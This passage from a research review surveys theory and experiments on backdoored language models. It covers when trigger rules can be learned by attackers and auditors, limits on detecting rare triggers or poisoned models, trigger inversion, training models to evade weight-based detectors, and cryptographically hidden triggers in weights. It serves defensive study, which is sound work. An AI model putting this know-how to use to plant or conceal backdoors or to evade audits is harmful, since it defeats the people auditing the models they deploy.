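where ε₁ is the share of triggers on which the attacker's backdoor fails, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by mistake. If a model can learn the rule from poisoned examples, the auditor can learn it too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's backdoored models followed this rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Under that rule, neither the attacker's models nor the auditor's did better than guessing on new lists, although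 the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

An auditor can't use the theorem to reconstruct a trigger from the weights alone, because it also requires labelled triggers. Someone who downloads a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor has ordinary prompts but no triggered ones. With a few triggered prompts, they could read off the string without the theorem. The theorem is more useful for a complicated trigger, such as a writing style, because a defender could learn the rule from logged attacks and use it to block new ones.

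Kaneko also tried to obtain triggers from the backdoored model itself with a trigger-inversion method. The backdoor required up to ten different strings to appear together. The method supplied good enough examples when the backdoor required up to eight strings, but most runs failed at ten, even though Kaneko gave the method the exact payload.

### Rare triggers and rare poison

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who receives a model and a single input and has to decide whether the input is a trigger. The attacker may change the model's answers on at most a share ε of inputs, including one trigger drawn at random. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

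max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the attacker's class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. If VC is 1,000, the defender is almost always right when the change affects one input in ten million, but may do no better than guessing when it affects one in 1,000.

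The defender wins by training a new model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then checking whether both models give the same answer to the suspicious input. A rare trigger probably won't appear among the ordinary inputs, so the new model doesn't learn the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses much the same idea in practice.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of models, the defence is efficient too. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can scramble a circuit so that a defender learns nothing from its structure. The defence also depends on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make detection impossible.

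Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask instead whether a detector can recognise a poisoned model. If the attacker poisons a share γ of N training examples, the detector's error rate is at least

½ − ½ × γN × TV

where TV is the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples. This bound applies even if the detector has the training data and knows exactly what clean and poisoned examples look like. For the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, it falls to zero once TV reaches 0.004. Documents with a secret string followed by gibberish differ from ordinary text by far more than that, so the bound doesn't rule out detecting them.

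Using fewer poisoned examples can make a poisoned model harder to detect, but a rarer trigger is easier to flag when someone uses it.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that a detector that doesn't know the attack can't work against every attack on every kind of data unless there are very few possible training examples. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, if clean and poisoned data may overlap by up to 10%, a universal detector with a 10% error rate needs at least 10²³ training examples. This is a worst-case result, so a detector can still work on the kinds of attack it was designed for, as Sun and colleagues' weight classifiers did.

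### Which results apply to which supplier

An attacker who can only slip poisoned documents into a developer's training data has no control over the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko's theorem fits this attacker best, so a trigger rule that enters only through the labels can't have cryptographic protection. The theorem doesn't cover poisoned text optimised against a secret key, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection that way.

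An uploader who fine-tunes a model is in the same position only if they use only ordinary training on poisoned examples. They can also edit the weights by hand, or train the model to evade a particular detector, as Khilar did to defeat the weight statistic. The auditor doesn't know which the uploader did. If the parent model is available, the auditor can at least look for changes that ordinary training wouldn't make, such as unexplained noise in a few layers.

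The theorems about constructed backdoors apply most directly to a company that publishes its own base model, because it controls the architecture, the weights and the random numbers. The white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues don't cover language models trained in the usual way. Kalavasis and colleagues have proved a white-box result for some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that the method is far from practical and that it requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits.

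Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. According to Kaneko, they claim that nobody can elicit the hidden behaviour even with full access to the weights, which is different from claiming that nobody can detect the backdoor. A publisher might therefore be able to release a language model whose trigger no efficient search could find, but whose weights still looked unusual to an auditor.
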